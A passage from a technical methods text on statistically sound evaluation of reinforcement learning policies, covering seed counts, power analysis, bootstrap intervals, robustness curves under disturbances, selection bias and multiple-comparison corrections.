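| 3 | 3.1 | 1,930 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1,270 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 830 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 570 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 350 |

With five seeds, running 100 episodes per policy instead of 20 lowers the detectable difference only from about 1,270 to 1,230.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, checked such figures by simulation. With five seeds, an ordinary t-test detected a true difference of two standard deviations 79% of the time, and Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different spreads, detected it 77% of the time. A difference of one standard deviation was detected 28% of the time with five seeds, 56% with ten and 87% with 20. They recommend Welch's test because it gave false positives less often than the alternatives.

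A significant result from too few seeds also exaggerates the difference. With five seeds per algorithm, an observed gap must reach about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant. If the true gap is one standard deviation, most studies will miss it, and those that find it will typically report a gap at least 50% too large.

Colas and colleagues then trained 192 SAC and 192 TD3 policies on HalfCheetah. SAC's mean score was 0.93 standard deviations higher. They conclude that detecting this difference takes 10 to 15 seeds per algorithm, although the standard calculation for normally distributed scores gives about 20. They also write that with five seeds the difference would have to be three to four times larger, but their power table implies that slightly more than twice as large would be enough.

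*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same calculation to reinforcement learning for language models. With the spread it measured, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 100. It warns that s has to be the spread across independent training runs, because using the variation between test questions, or between saved versions from one run, gives a meaningless seed count.

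As with shared starting states, giving both algorithms the same training seeds reduces the error only if the paired results are positively correlated (*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, 2025). Bjorck and colleagues found correlations close to zero between paired runs of a single algorithm that shared their initial weights and first experience. Results from two different algorithms are unlikely to be more strongly correlated.

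Pairing can also make a test less sensitive when there are few seeds. A paired test on five differences estimates the spread less precisely than a two-sample test on ten scores, so if the paired scores are uncorrelated, pairing raises the smallest detectable difference from 2.0 to 2.4 standard deviations. With five training seeds, pairing helps only if the correlation is above about 0.3.

### Where the warnings about five seeds came from

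*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports ten training runs of TRPO, a standard algorithm, on HalfCheetah that differed only in their random seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The test compared averages over the whole of training, so it doesn't describe the final policies alone. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a test at the 5% level would find a difference in about six of them by chance. The result therefore shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do.

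*How Many Random Seeds?* reports a similar false alarm with DDPG, another standard algorithm. Two groups of five runs of identical code on HalfCheetah differed with p = 0.031. The paper also includes a power analysis for comparing two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. In a pilot with five seeds per version, their mean scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the difference wasn't significant. If the true difference was the observed 1,382 points, a test with five seeds per version had a 51% chance of missing it. With ten seeds per version, the chance fell to 19%.

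Those percentages are for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. For the more common two-sided test, the chances of missing the difference are about 65% and 31%, so ten seeds fall short of the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting it.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer also tested the assumptions behind their calculation. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them and counted how often a test at the 5% significance level found a difference. With five runs per group, the false positive rate was slightly above 5% for Welch's test and about 10% for a test based on bootstrap intervals.

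A bigger problem was that the pilot can underestimate the standard deviation. An estimate from five runs is 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. For one difference they considered, a 40% underestimate reduced the recommended number of seeds from 17 to 7. They advise using 20 runs in the pilot and then more seeds than the calculation recommends. For a typical comparison, a pilot that size is as large as the experiment it is meant to plan. Starting from published spreads for the same algorithm and task takes less computation.

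Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) had already used 20 seeds in *GEP-PG*. They trained 40 DDPG policies on each of two tasks, drew two groups of 20 at random and compared them, repeating the draw 1,000 times. Between 0% and 5.1% of the comparisons showed a difference, depending on the task, the score and the test. From this, they concluded that 20 seeds were enough to deal with the variance.

That conclusion goes too far, because the study measured only false positives. A valid 5% test has about the same false-positive rate with five seeds as with 20, but the extra seeds improve the chance of detecting a real difference. Seven of the eight reported false-positive rates were also exactly 0%, whereas a valid 5% test should find about 50 differences in 1,000 independent comparisons. The groups may have shared runs, which would make them look more alike.

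### Seed counts in 2026

The survey *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 training runs as standard. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds on eight tasks to check how the results would look with fewer. With three seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training and the ranking of the methods was unclear. On most tasks, adding seeds beyond five narrowed the confidence interval only slightly relative to the mean score.

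That finding supports using five seeds to estimate one method's performance to within a few per cent, but not to separate two methods whose scores differ by less than that. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores. This is not unusual. If scores are normally distributed, there is a 22% chance that the standard deviation of three runs will be less than half the true value.

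*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) separated the error due to test episodes from the variation between training seeds, though in a small grid world rather than robot control. The study trained two kinds of network with the same 30 seeds and reran every saved policy three times with new random draws. About 25% of the variation in the measured gap between the networks came from the test episodes, and most of the rest came from real differences between seeds.

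| True gap in success rate | Seeds, one test run each | Seeds, three test runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 3 |
| 10 points | 11 | 9 |
| 5 points | 43 | 36 |

The estimate of three seeds is too low because the calculation treats the spread as known. A paired t-test would need about five. Pairing doesn't seem to have helped, since the spread of the 30 differences was close to what independent seeds would give.

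The same study shows a case where extra episodes help more than extra seeds. It also scored each run by whether the policy had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks during training. About 76% of the variation in this pass/fail result came from the test episodes, and repeating the test changed the result for 8 of 30 policies. Detecting a 10-percentage-point gap in the share of runs that acquired the task would take 93 seeds with one test per policy and 46 with three. Labeling policies "robust" or "not robust" after a few episodes is likely to be unreliable for the same reason.

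In other tasks, scores barely differ between seeds. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports the spread over three training seeds separately from the uncertainty due to test episodes, which is good practice. On the hardest group of LIBERO tasks, one type of policy succeeded in 89.1% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between seeds. Each seed's score came from 500 episodes, and independent episodes alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the estimate of $\sigma_B^2$ would be negative. Running every policy from the same starting states could explain the small spread, as could chance, since there were only three seeds.

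*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured larger differences between seeds for policies trained from recorded data. The standard deviation between seeds averaged 5 to 7 percentage points on four navigation and manipulation tasks. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 10-point difference in success rate would take five seeds per algorithm, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 17.

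The power calculation can also be used to check whether a published experiment had enough seeds. *SmallSatSim* (2026), a simulator for small spacecraft, used five training seeds and 100 episodes for each disturbance. With several disturbances combined, SAC policies succeeded in 88.0% of episodes after ordinary training and 96.6% after training with randomised physics. If the episodes are treated as independent, an experiment with five seeds would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, 8.6 points, only if $\sigma_B$ was about 3 points or less.

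The number of seeds needed depends on the algorithm as well as the task. Bjorck and colleagues found that much of the variance in their experiments came from a few runs that never learned the task. Changes to the algorithm that prevented most of these failures reduced the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by a factor of more than three. With a third of the standard deviation, the same precision takes about a ninth as many seeds.

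### Policies that differ only when something goes wrong

A disturbance can separate policies that score alike without it. Policy k's mean return under a disturbance is its nominal mean minus its drop, so the between-seed variance becomes

$$\sigma_{B,\text{disturbed}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{nominal}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{drop}}^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\text{nominal}, \text{drop})$$

Suppose the nominal means have a standard deviation of 300 across seeds, and the drops in score under the disturbance have a standard deviation of 520. If the two are uncorrelated, the scores under the disturbance have a standard deviation of about 600, and you need about four times as many seeds for the same precision. But if the policies with the highest nominal scores also lose the most, the two are positively correlated and the spread may shrink.

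The spread in success rates between training seeds is likely to be largest at intermediate disturbances. Without a push, every policy may succeed almost every time, and under a violent push all of them fail, so there is little or no spread in either case. Under a moderate push, half the policies might succeed in 90% of episodes and the other half in 20%, which gives a between-seed standard deviation of 35 points. Five seeds with 20 episodes each would then have a standard error of 16 points, so a seed count chosen from results without a push would be far too low.

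Few studies have directly measured between-seed variance with and without a disturbance, and the best evidence from robotics is qualitative. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes peg-insertion policies that learned different techniques from different seeds. Some turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but depended on precise timing, and it tended to fail on the real robot. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that for one type of policy on a real arm, the main difference between training seeds was whether the arm started moving at all.

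Reveron-Fonseca offers a close parallel, using different maps instead of different disturbances. For the network without memory, the variance between seeds in average success was 0.0032. The variance from particular seeds doing better or worse on particular maps was 0.0184, nearly six times as large. Policies with similar averages therefore succeeded on different maps. If disturbances behave like maps, two seeds with the same overall robustness score may have quite different weaknesses.

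The spread doesn't always grow. In *SmallSatSim*, every policy trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, succeeded in every episode under every disturbance, so the measured difference between seeds was zero.

A tester can measure how a disturbance changes the between-seed variance by training ten policies from different seeds and running each for 100 episodes in the nominal environment and 100 in the disturbed one. The within-policy variance $\sigma_W^2$ also tends to change under a disturbance, so the tester has to estimate it separately for each condition and subtract $\sigma_W^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of episodes per policy, from the variance of the policy means before comparing the two conditions. To estimate the average drop in performance, the tester should compute each policy's drop first, then average the drops and use their spread to estimate the uncertainty.

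### Choosing the best seeds, checkpoints or settings

None of these calculations holds if researchers report only selected results. Henderson and colleagues note that papers sometimes train several policies and report only the best few. In the invented example, the best five of ten policies would average about 460 points above the algorithm's mean, and the best one would score about 960 points above it. An algorithm would therefore appear to beat an identical baseline if only its top five seeds were reported but all of the baseline's seeds were.

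Running new test episodes doesn't fix this. Only about 80 points of the best policy's 960-point lead come from lucky episodes. The other 880 come from the policy being better, so it will score well again, but its score isn't typical of what the algorithm produces. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari games, warns that choosing which seeds to report can become an unacknowledged multiple-comparisons problem.

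Dropping failed runs is the same error applied to the worst results. Patterson and colleagues advise caution about discarding runs because reinforcement learning researchers seldom have outside knowledge that would justify it. In Bjorck and colleagues' walker task, removing the runs that never learned would have greatly reduced the variance, but someone using the algorithm would still have had runs fail.

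Selecting the best training seed is a reasonable way to find one good controller, as long as the selection is openly stated as part of the method. For *Emergent Dexterity*, the researchers trained several policies, tested each with random noise added to its actions, and used the one that succeeded most often. They report that success rate under this noise correlates well with performance on the real robot. Comparing the method with another, however, requires repeating the whole procedure. Five repetitions of "train ten and keep the best" take 50 training runs and count as five results.

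Choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a policy saved during training, is another way to pick a lucky score. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer used two scores in *GEP-PG*. One averages the last 100 test episodes, ten from each of the last ten checkpoints. The other takes the best checkpoint from the whole run and scores it on 100 episodes. Both are legitimate, but the second measures a policy the algorithm found at some point in training, which may be much better than the one it ended with. The two scores mostly agreed on HalfCheetah but differed considerably on a task with unstable learning.

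The episodes used to choose a checkpoint can't also provide its final score. If a run tests 1,000 equally good checkpoints on ten episodes each, with a standard deviation of 800 between episodes, the highest average will be about 820 points too high. Always using the last checkpoint avoids this bias but can add noise. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds and averaged each seed's score over its last few checkpoints. For one algorithm, DQN, scores varied more across seeds when only the final checkpoint was used. Some of the apparent variance between seeds can therefore come from when training stopped.

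The same inflation occurs when researchers tune an algorithm's settings on the robustness test itself. In the invented example, if they try 20 equally good settings with three seeds and 20 episodes each, the best setting's average will be about 670 points too high. Training that setting again with new seeds gives a score without the inflation due to luck. But the setting may still be fitted to the particular pushes or obstacles used for tuning, so the final test also needs disturbances that weren't used to choose it.

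Unequal tuning can affect a comparison more than the number of seeds or episodes. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper with two network sizes and five seeds each. The average score was 2,790 (standard error 62) with the smaller network and 61 (standard error 33) with the larger one. More seeds with the larger network would have given a more precise estimate of its average score, but would not have shown that a different setting would solve the problem. Each method in a comparison therefore needs a similar amount of tuning.

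Reveron-Fonseca's second experiment kept these choices separate from the result. Learning rates were chosen using three training seeds that were then excluded, and checkpoints were chosen using one set of maps. The final scores came from 64 new maps, used only after the main analysis was settled. A robustness test can do the same by reserving some training seeds and disturbances for tuning, choosing checkpoints on separate episodes, and running the final disturbances once.

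## How should results be reported across seeds and disturbance sizes?

A paper should report each trained policy's average return, an interval based on the spread of those averages, and a curve of performance against disturbance size, starting with no disturbance. With five training seeds, it can also plot every policy separately. If it reports a worst case, the tester should find the worst condition with one set of episodes and measure it with another, because the lowest of several noisy averages is usually below that condition's true average.

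### Three numbers after a plus-or-minus sign

Suppose five policies trained with the same algorithm have average returns of 2,900, 2,700, 2,600, 2,400 and 900 under a push. Their mean is 2,300, and a paper could report any of three margins with it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √(2,580,000/4) | 803 | How much the policies differ |
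| Standard error | 803/√5 | 359 | Typical error in the mean of five policies |
| 95% confidence interval | 2,300 ± 2.78 × 359 | 1,303 to 3,297 | A range that should contain the algorithm's true mean in 95% of studies |

The same data could therefore appear as 2,300 ± 803, ± 359 or ± 997, so a caption has to state the measure and the number of seeds. With more seeds, the standard error and the confidence interval shrink towards zero, while the standard deviation approaches its true value. With five seeds, a band of one standard error either side of the mean contains the true mean only about 63% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for a 95% interval.

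The multiplier of 2.78 assumes that the policies' scores are roughly normally distributed. The policy that scored 900 makes that doubtful, and the upper limit of 3,297 is higher than any of the five scores. The mean can also describe a typical policy poorly. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN on Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The mean return was about −425, but most agents scored about −450 and a few scored about −250.

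To describe the range of policies an algorithm produces, they suggest a tolerance interval, which contains a chosen share of all future policies, such as 90%, with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This takes many more seeds than most studies have. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the tester needs at least 46 policies for the range from the lowest to the highest score to cover 90% of future policies with 95% confidence. With five policies, the chance that the range covers that share is 8%.

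The episode time limit also affects the spread of results. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter limits gave better average scores and much less variation between runs, because an agent that got stuck had less time to lose reward. A time limit can cap the losses of a robot stuck behind an obstacle in the same way, so two papers with different limits may report different spreads for equally robust policies.

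### Resampling policies, then episodes

The bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a normal distribution. For a test with K policies and n episodes each, the nested version works as follows:

1. Draw K policies at random from the K tested, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each policy drawn, draw n of its episodes with replacement.
3. Average the returns within each policy, then average over the policies.
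4. Repeat the first three steps about 10,000 times.
5. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

Resampling all K × n episodes as one pool treats episodes from the same policy as independent, which makes the interval far too narrow. Resampling episodes within each resampled policy causes a smaller error in the other direction, because each policy's average already includes the noise from its episodes and resampling adds that noise again. If the policies didn't differ at all, a nested interval with many seeds would be about 41% too wide. For an algorithm's mean return, resampling the policies alone is usually enough.

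The resampling also has to preserve anything the episodes share. If all policies run from the same bank of starting states, the tester should draw one list of starts per repetition and use it for every policy. Likewise, if the same policies face every disturbance, the tester should draw one list of policies per repetition and use it for every disturbance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), recommends a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each task separately. That works for a benchmark where each task has its own training runs, but in a robustness test it treats the same five policies as new ones under each disturbance. Suppose the policies' true means have a standard deviation of 600, and each policy is above or below average by the same amount under all 24 disturbances. The standard error of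 the overall mean is then 268, but the stratified bootstrap would give about 55.

No version of the bootstrap is reliable with three to five seeds. If only the policies are resampled and there are three of them, one of the 27 possible draws picks the lowest-scoring policy all three times, and another picks the highest-scoring one all three times. Each makes up 3.7% of draws, more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the "95% interval" always runs from the lowest policy average to the highest. For symmetrically distributed scores, this interval misses the true mean in a quarter of studies. With five policies and normally distributed scores, it misses in about one study in six.

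In the example with scores from 900 to 2,900, the bootstrap interval is about 1,580 to 2,760, compared with 1,303 to 3,297 from the t-distribution. The bootstrap interval is narrower because the bootstrap can only reuse policies already in the sample, so its width shouldn't be read as greater precision. Agarwal and colleagues advise 20 to 30 runs for bootstrapping a single task. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) also warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, though it uses them to estimate the minimum number of samples a comparison needs.

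Other intervals are also unreliable when failures are rare. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of DQN runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, scored very badly. The chance of seeing none of these bad runs is 60% with ten seeds and 77% with five. In a ten-run sample without any, four of the intervals they tried missed the true mean. An interval based on Bernstein's inequality, which assumes very little about the distribution, contained it. But that interval is so wide that separating DQN from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

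### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean (IQM) for benchmarks with many tasks and few runs. It averages the middle half of the scores. This keeps one extreme score from dominating the result, while using more of the data than the median does.

For the five policies, dropping the highest and lowest scores leaves 2,700, 2,600 and 2,400, so the IQM is 2,567. It would be the same if the worst policy had scored 0 instead of 900. The IQM leaves out the lowest scores, which are needed to measure how often training produces a policy that can't handle a push.

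Pooling disturbances makes this worse. Five policies under 24 disturbances give 120 scores, and the IQM drops the lowest 30. If all five policies fail completely under the same six disturbances, those failures may be exactly the 30 scores it drops, and the IQM would be the same if they were just below the other scores instead of zero.

Patterson and colleagues similarly argue that dropping agents that fail catastrophically hides a real shortcoming of the algorithm. They found rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested, including a few agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode. They accept the IQM for averaging across tasks, its intended use, because trivial or nearly impossible tasks can distort the mean.

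The best reply in favour of Agarwal and colleagues is that they don't rely on the IQM alone. They also recommend performance profiles, which show the whole distribution. For policies with average returns $\bar R_1, \ldots, \bar R_K$, the profile at a score x is

$$\hat F(x) = \frac{\text{number of policies with } \bar R_k > x}{K}$$

In the example, the profile is 80% at a score of 2,000, 60% at 2,500 and 0% at 3,000. The failed policy appears as a drop from 100% to 80% at 900. If one algorithm's profile is higher than another's at every score, that algorithm is the better choice whatever score a user requires. If the profiles cross, the choice depends on the required score. Profiles can pool several tasks, but a pooled profile can't show whether one policy failed everywhere or several failed under one disturbance each. Plotting a separate profile for each disturbance distinguishes these cases.

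The tester can report the mean of the lowest fifth or tenth of the policies alongside the IQM. With five seeds, the lowest fifth is a single policy, so this mean is useful only in larger studies.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), one of the larger studies, trained 50 policies per task with its new method, RARL, and 50 with the baseline, TRPO. It then sorted each method's policies by return and plotted the return at each percentile. This plot gives the same information as a performance profile, with the axes swapped. With 50 policies, the tenth percentile is roughly the fifth-lowest score, so the plot can show how bad the weaker policies are. Five policies are too few to estimate the tenth percentile this way, because the lowest of five scores is on average at about the 17th percentile.

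The plots show differences that a table of the best policies leaves out. On Hopper without a disturbance, Pinto and colleagues' best TRPO policy averaged 3,614 and their best RARL policy 3,590, so the table alone shows no advantage for RARL. Over all 50 policies, however, RARL had a higher mean and much less variation between runs.

Readers can misread percentile plots that compare results with and without a disturbance, because each curve is sorted separately. Suppose one policy's return falls from 3,000 to 1,000 under a push and another's falls from 2,000 to 1,900. The sorted returns are 2,000 and 3,000 without the push, and 1,000 and 1,900 with it, so the plot seems to show losses of 1,000 and 1,100. The first policy actually lost 2,000 and the second lost 100. A scatter plot of each policy's return without the disturbance against its return with it avoids this problem.

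### How repeatable is one policy?

A policy's performance can also vary from one episode to the next, which Flageat and colleagues call policy reproducibility. They recommend measuring it with the median absolute deviation (MAD) and the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of return. Falls affect the two measures very differently. In the table, a robot's returns average 3,000 when it recovers from a push and 600 when it falls, with a standard deviation of 100 within each group.

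| Share of episodes with a fall | MAD | IQR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67 | 135 | 100 |
| 20% | 93 | 202 | 965 |
| 30% | 124 | 2,340 | 1,104 |

The MAD hardly changes at either fall rate, and the IQR jumps only once the fall rate passes 25%. At 20%, only the standard deviation changes much, and that change could come from either a few falls or general unevenness.

Flageat and colleagues' score is the mean return minus α times the MAD, so the user's choice of α can decide the ranking. For Ant with noise on the actions, SAC had a mean return of 6,752 and a MAD of 119. R-ES, a method that searches for policies with high and consistent returns, had a mean of 4,790 and a MAD of 0.55. From these figures, R-ES overtakes SAC when α reaches about 17. With noise only in the starting state, SAC's MAD was 1.7, and R-ES doesn't overtake it until α is about 1,300. Flageat and colleagues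 plot the scores for starting-state noise over a range of α. Their table covers every kind of noise but lists scores for Ant only at α = 0 and α = 2,000, so readers have to calculate the scores for values in between from the means and MADs.

One entry in their table must be missing a minus sign. With α = 200, the table lists 16,279 for TD3 on HalfCheetah with starting-state noise, but the mean return was 3,400 and the penalty can only lower that. Reporting the mean and the spread separately makes such errors easier to catch.

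Repeatability is different from robustness. Flageat and colleagues trained and tested policies under the same noise, so their results don't show how the policies cope with an unfamiliar disturbance. They also measure whether a policy behaves the same way each time, for instance by comparing how long each foot touches the ground. Eysenbach and Levine's maximum entropy policy should do poorly on Pusher by that kind of measure because it takes different routes to the goal, even though that variety is what got the puck past the blocks.

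### Performance against disturbance size

A robustness curve plots return or success rate against the size of the disturbance. It should include the result in the nominal environment, at disturbance size zero, so that readers can tell a policy that loses performance under disturbance from one that performed poorly to begin with.

Suppose two policies have these average returns under a push:

| Push (newtons) | Strong policy | Weak policy | Strong: share kept | Weak: share kept |
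|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 2,900 | 990 | 97% | 99% |
| 100 | 2,600 | 950 | 87% | 95% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 850 | 50% | 85% |
| 200 | 600 | 600 | 20% | 60% |

The weak policy keeps a larger share of its nominal return at every push, but its return is never higher than the strong policy's. It may barely move the robot, and so have little return to lose. Someone choosing a controller for this task should look at the raw returns. The share kept is useful for comparing losses across tasks with different reward scales, as long as the nominal return is reported with it.

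The share of return a policy keeps also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. A policy that drops from 1,000 to 500 keeps 50%, but if 1,000 points were added to every return, it would drop from 2,000 to 1,500 and keep 75%. The ratio makes no sense when returns are negative, as in Pusher, because a policy that drops from −30 to −60 would keep 200%. Subtracting the score of a policy that does nothing from each return gives the scale a meaningful zero.

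The area under each curve summarizes it in one number. Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area by the 200-newton range gives 2,200 for the strong policy and 898 for the weak one. These are the average returns if every push strength from 0 to 200 newtons is equally likely. If the tester first divides each curve by its nominal return, the ranking reverses, with 73% for the strong policy and 90% for the weak one. The result also depends on where the range ends, since extending it to sizes where every policy fails adds only low scores. When the sizes are unevenly spaced, a plain average of the points gives extra weight to the part of the range with the most tests.

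Another summary is the largest disturbance a policy survives at a stated success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 100, 97, 91, 70 and 30 of 100 episodes at the five push sizes. The observed rate is at least 90% up to 100 newtons, but the 91 successes at that size are compatible with a true rate well below 90%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, the policy has to succeed in at least 96 of 100 episodes, which it does only up to 50 newtons. The policy should also meet this threshold at every smaller size tested, because otherwise a lucky result at a large size could determine the reported maximum.

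An average success curve can have a shape that no single policy's curve has. If five policies always survive pushes below 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 newtons respectively and always fall above those limits, their average success rate declines in steps of 20 points. It looks as if each policy gets gradually worse as the pushes get stronger, when each one fails abruptly. Thin lines for individual policies behind the average make the abrupt failures visible. Eysenbach and Levine plot their five training seeds this way in a test with altered rewards.

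Some disturbances, such as changes in mass, can increase or decrease a value. Pinto and colleagues trained Hopper with a torso mass of 3.53 and plotted returns for different masses. A heavier torso may cause more trouble than a lighter one, so the horizontal axis should show the actual mass instead of the size of the change. Pinto and colleagues also changed mass and friction together and plotted the returns as a heatmap, which can reveal combinations that are harder than either change alone.

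### The lowest of several noisy averages

Suppose a policy has the same true return under ten disturbances, and each measured average has an independent standard error of 100. The lowest of the ten will be about 154 points below the true return on average, purely by chance. The error grows with the number of conditions:

| Equal conditions | Average error in the minimum |
|---|---|
| 2 | −56 |
| 5 | −116 |
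| 10 | −154 |
| 24 | −195 |
| 100 | −251 |

A paper that tests more disturbances therefore tends to report a lower worst case, even if its policies are just as robust. Sharing starting states between conditions reduces this bias, because errors that affect all conditions equally don't change which one scores lowest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure for ten conditions falls from 154 to 109.

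A tester can split the episodes into two sets, use the first to choose the worst condition, and report that condition's average over the second. This average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen condition's return, but it is too high as an estimate of the true minimum if the wrong condition was chosen. For example, suppose two conditions have true returns of 1,000 and 1,100, and each measured average has a standard error of 100. Taking the lower measured average gives 980 on average, while choosing on one set and measuring on another of the same size gives 1,024. In general, the lowest measured average is never too high on average and the split estimate is never too low, so reporting both shows how much the selection matters.

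When the claim is about an algorithm, the tester has to choose the worst condition with some training seeds and measure it with others to remove the selection bias. New episodes with the same policies aren't enough, because most of the error may come from the small number of training seeds. In the earlier example, the between-seed standard deviation is 600, and the mean of five policies with 20 episodes each has a standard error of 280. If each policy's strengths and weaknesses are unrelated from one condition to the next, the lowest mean among ten conditions with equal true means will be about 431 too low. Measuring that condition again with new episodes from the same five policies still gives a mean about 396 too low.

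Picking the best of several policies causes the same error in the other direction. Agarwal and colleagues warn about this in papers that report the maximum over runs or checkpoints. If ten equally good policies each have a standard error of 100 points, the one with the highest score will look about 154 points better than it is, on average. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes, as in SMERL's protocol, removes this error.

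### Searching for the worst disturbance

A fixed grid is easy to repeat and tests every policy under the same conditions, but it can miss a weakness between its points. If a robot falls only when a push comes from within one 30-degree range of directions, a test with eight directions 45 degrees apart has a one-in-three chance of missing that range. Grids also grow quickly, since ten values each for the direction, force, duration and timing of a push make 10,000 conditions.

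A search can instead concentrate on the damaging disturbances. In the peg-insertion test, Eysenbach and Levine used CMA-ES, a search algorithm that needs only a score for each candidate, here a possible displacement of the hole. It draws a set of candidates from a normal distribution, runs the policy with each, moves the distribution towards the most damaging ones, adjusts its width and shape, and repeats. Eysenbach and Levine ran a separate search for each of the two policies, so each faced disturbances aimed at its own weaknesses.

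If CMA-ES stops before it finds the most damaging position, a policy looks more robust than it is, so the maximum entropy policy's advantage at 1.5 and 2 centimetres is convincing only if the search was thorough. Eysenbach and Levine don't report how many positions they tried, how many episodes they ran at each or how many training seeds they used. The search could also be harder for the maximum entropy policy, because sampling actions makes its scores noisier. With the same number of episodes, CMA-ES may find a less damaging position for that policy, which would exaggerate its advantage.

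Testing both policies at all the worst positions found by either search takes little compute and can show whether a search missed something. If the maximum entropy policy does worse at a position found for the standard policy than at the worst position found by its own search, that search missed a worse position. Repeating each search from several starting points also helps. The final score should come from new episodes at the chosen position, because the search tends to pick positions where chance lowered the policy's score.

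For changes to the reward, Eysenbach and Levine's theory gives a formula for the worst reward function in the set they considered, so they could calculate it without a search.

RARL uses a stronger kind of adversary. Pinto and colleagues froze each trained policy and then trained a second policy to apply forces that lower its return. This adversary receives the robot's state at every step, so it can vary the timing and strength of its pushes in response, which a grid of pushes at fixed times can't do. On Hopper, it pushed horizontally against the robot's motion while the robot was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, it applied forces that counteracted gravity and reduced friction.

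RARL's policies performed better than TRPO's against these adversaries, but Pinto and colleagues note that RARL had trained against similar ones, so the test favours it. Their separate tests with changed mass and friction are better evidence that RARL's robustness extends to other disturbances.

Training an adversary can also fail to find a policy's weakness. If it succeeds 60% of the time, a single adversary misses the weakness in 40% of tests, while five independently trained adversaries all miss it in about 1%. The tester should train several adversaries for each policy and rerun the most damaging one on new episodes. A paper also needs to state the adversary's force limit, where it can push and how long it trained. Pinto and colleagues point out that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. Plotting return against the adversary's force limit gives a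 robustness curve for adversarial pushes.

The lowest return found by any search method, once confirmed on new episodes, can only be an upper estimate of the true worst-case return. A sensible report gives the policy's return under the worst disturbance found, along with the amount of searching done.

### Testing many conditions at once

A robustness curve with ten sizes and separate 95% intervals is likely to have at least one interval that misses. If the errors are independent, all ten contain their true values in only 60% of studies. *Position* sets a stricter standard for comparing algorithms:

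$$\Pr\bigl(\text{every true score } y_i \text{ lies in its interval } [Y_i^-, Y_i^+]\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The simplest way to meet this standard for the ten points is the Bonferroni correction, which here means using 99.5% intervals. With few seeds, this makes the intervals much wider. The multiplier on the standard error rises from 2.26 to 3.69 with ten seeds and from 2.78 to 5.60 with five. For the five policies with a standard error of 359, the margin would grow from 997 to about 2,010, nearly as large as their mean.

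The bootstrap can't provide such high confidence from so few seeds. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) divides the permitted error by the number of algorithms times the number of environments, and uses 10,000 bootstrap samples because the resulting percentiles are so extreme. With four algorithms and 24 conditions, the permitted 5% error would be split 96 ways, leaving 0.026% at each end of an interval. But when a tester resamples five policies, 0.032% of the samples contain only the lowest-scoring one. Each condition's interval would therefore stop at the lowest and highest policy scores, and more bootstrap samples couldn't widen it.

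With 20 or more seeds, a joint bootstrap is better. In each repetition, the tester resamples the policies, keeping each policy's results under all conditions together, and records the largest standardised error across the conditions. The 95th percentile of these errors gives one multiplier for the whole curve. If results are strongly correlated across conditions, as they usually are for neighbouring push sizes, the intervals will be narrower than with an equal split of the error.

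For tests of a difference between two algorithms, Holm's method is always at least as sensitive as dividing the error equally among the conditions. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 24 conditions, the smallest must be below 0.05/24, the next below 0.05/23, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

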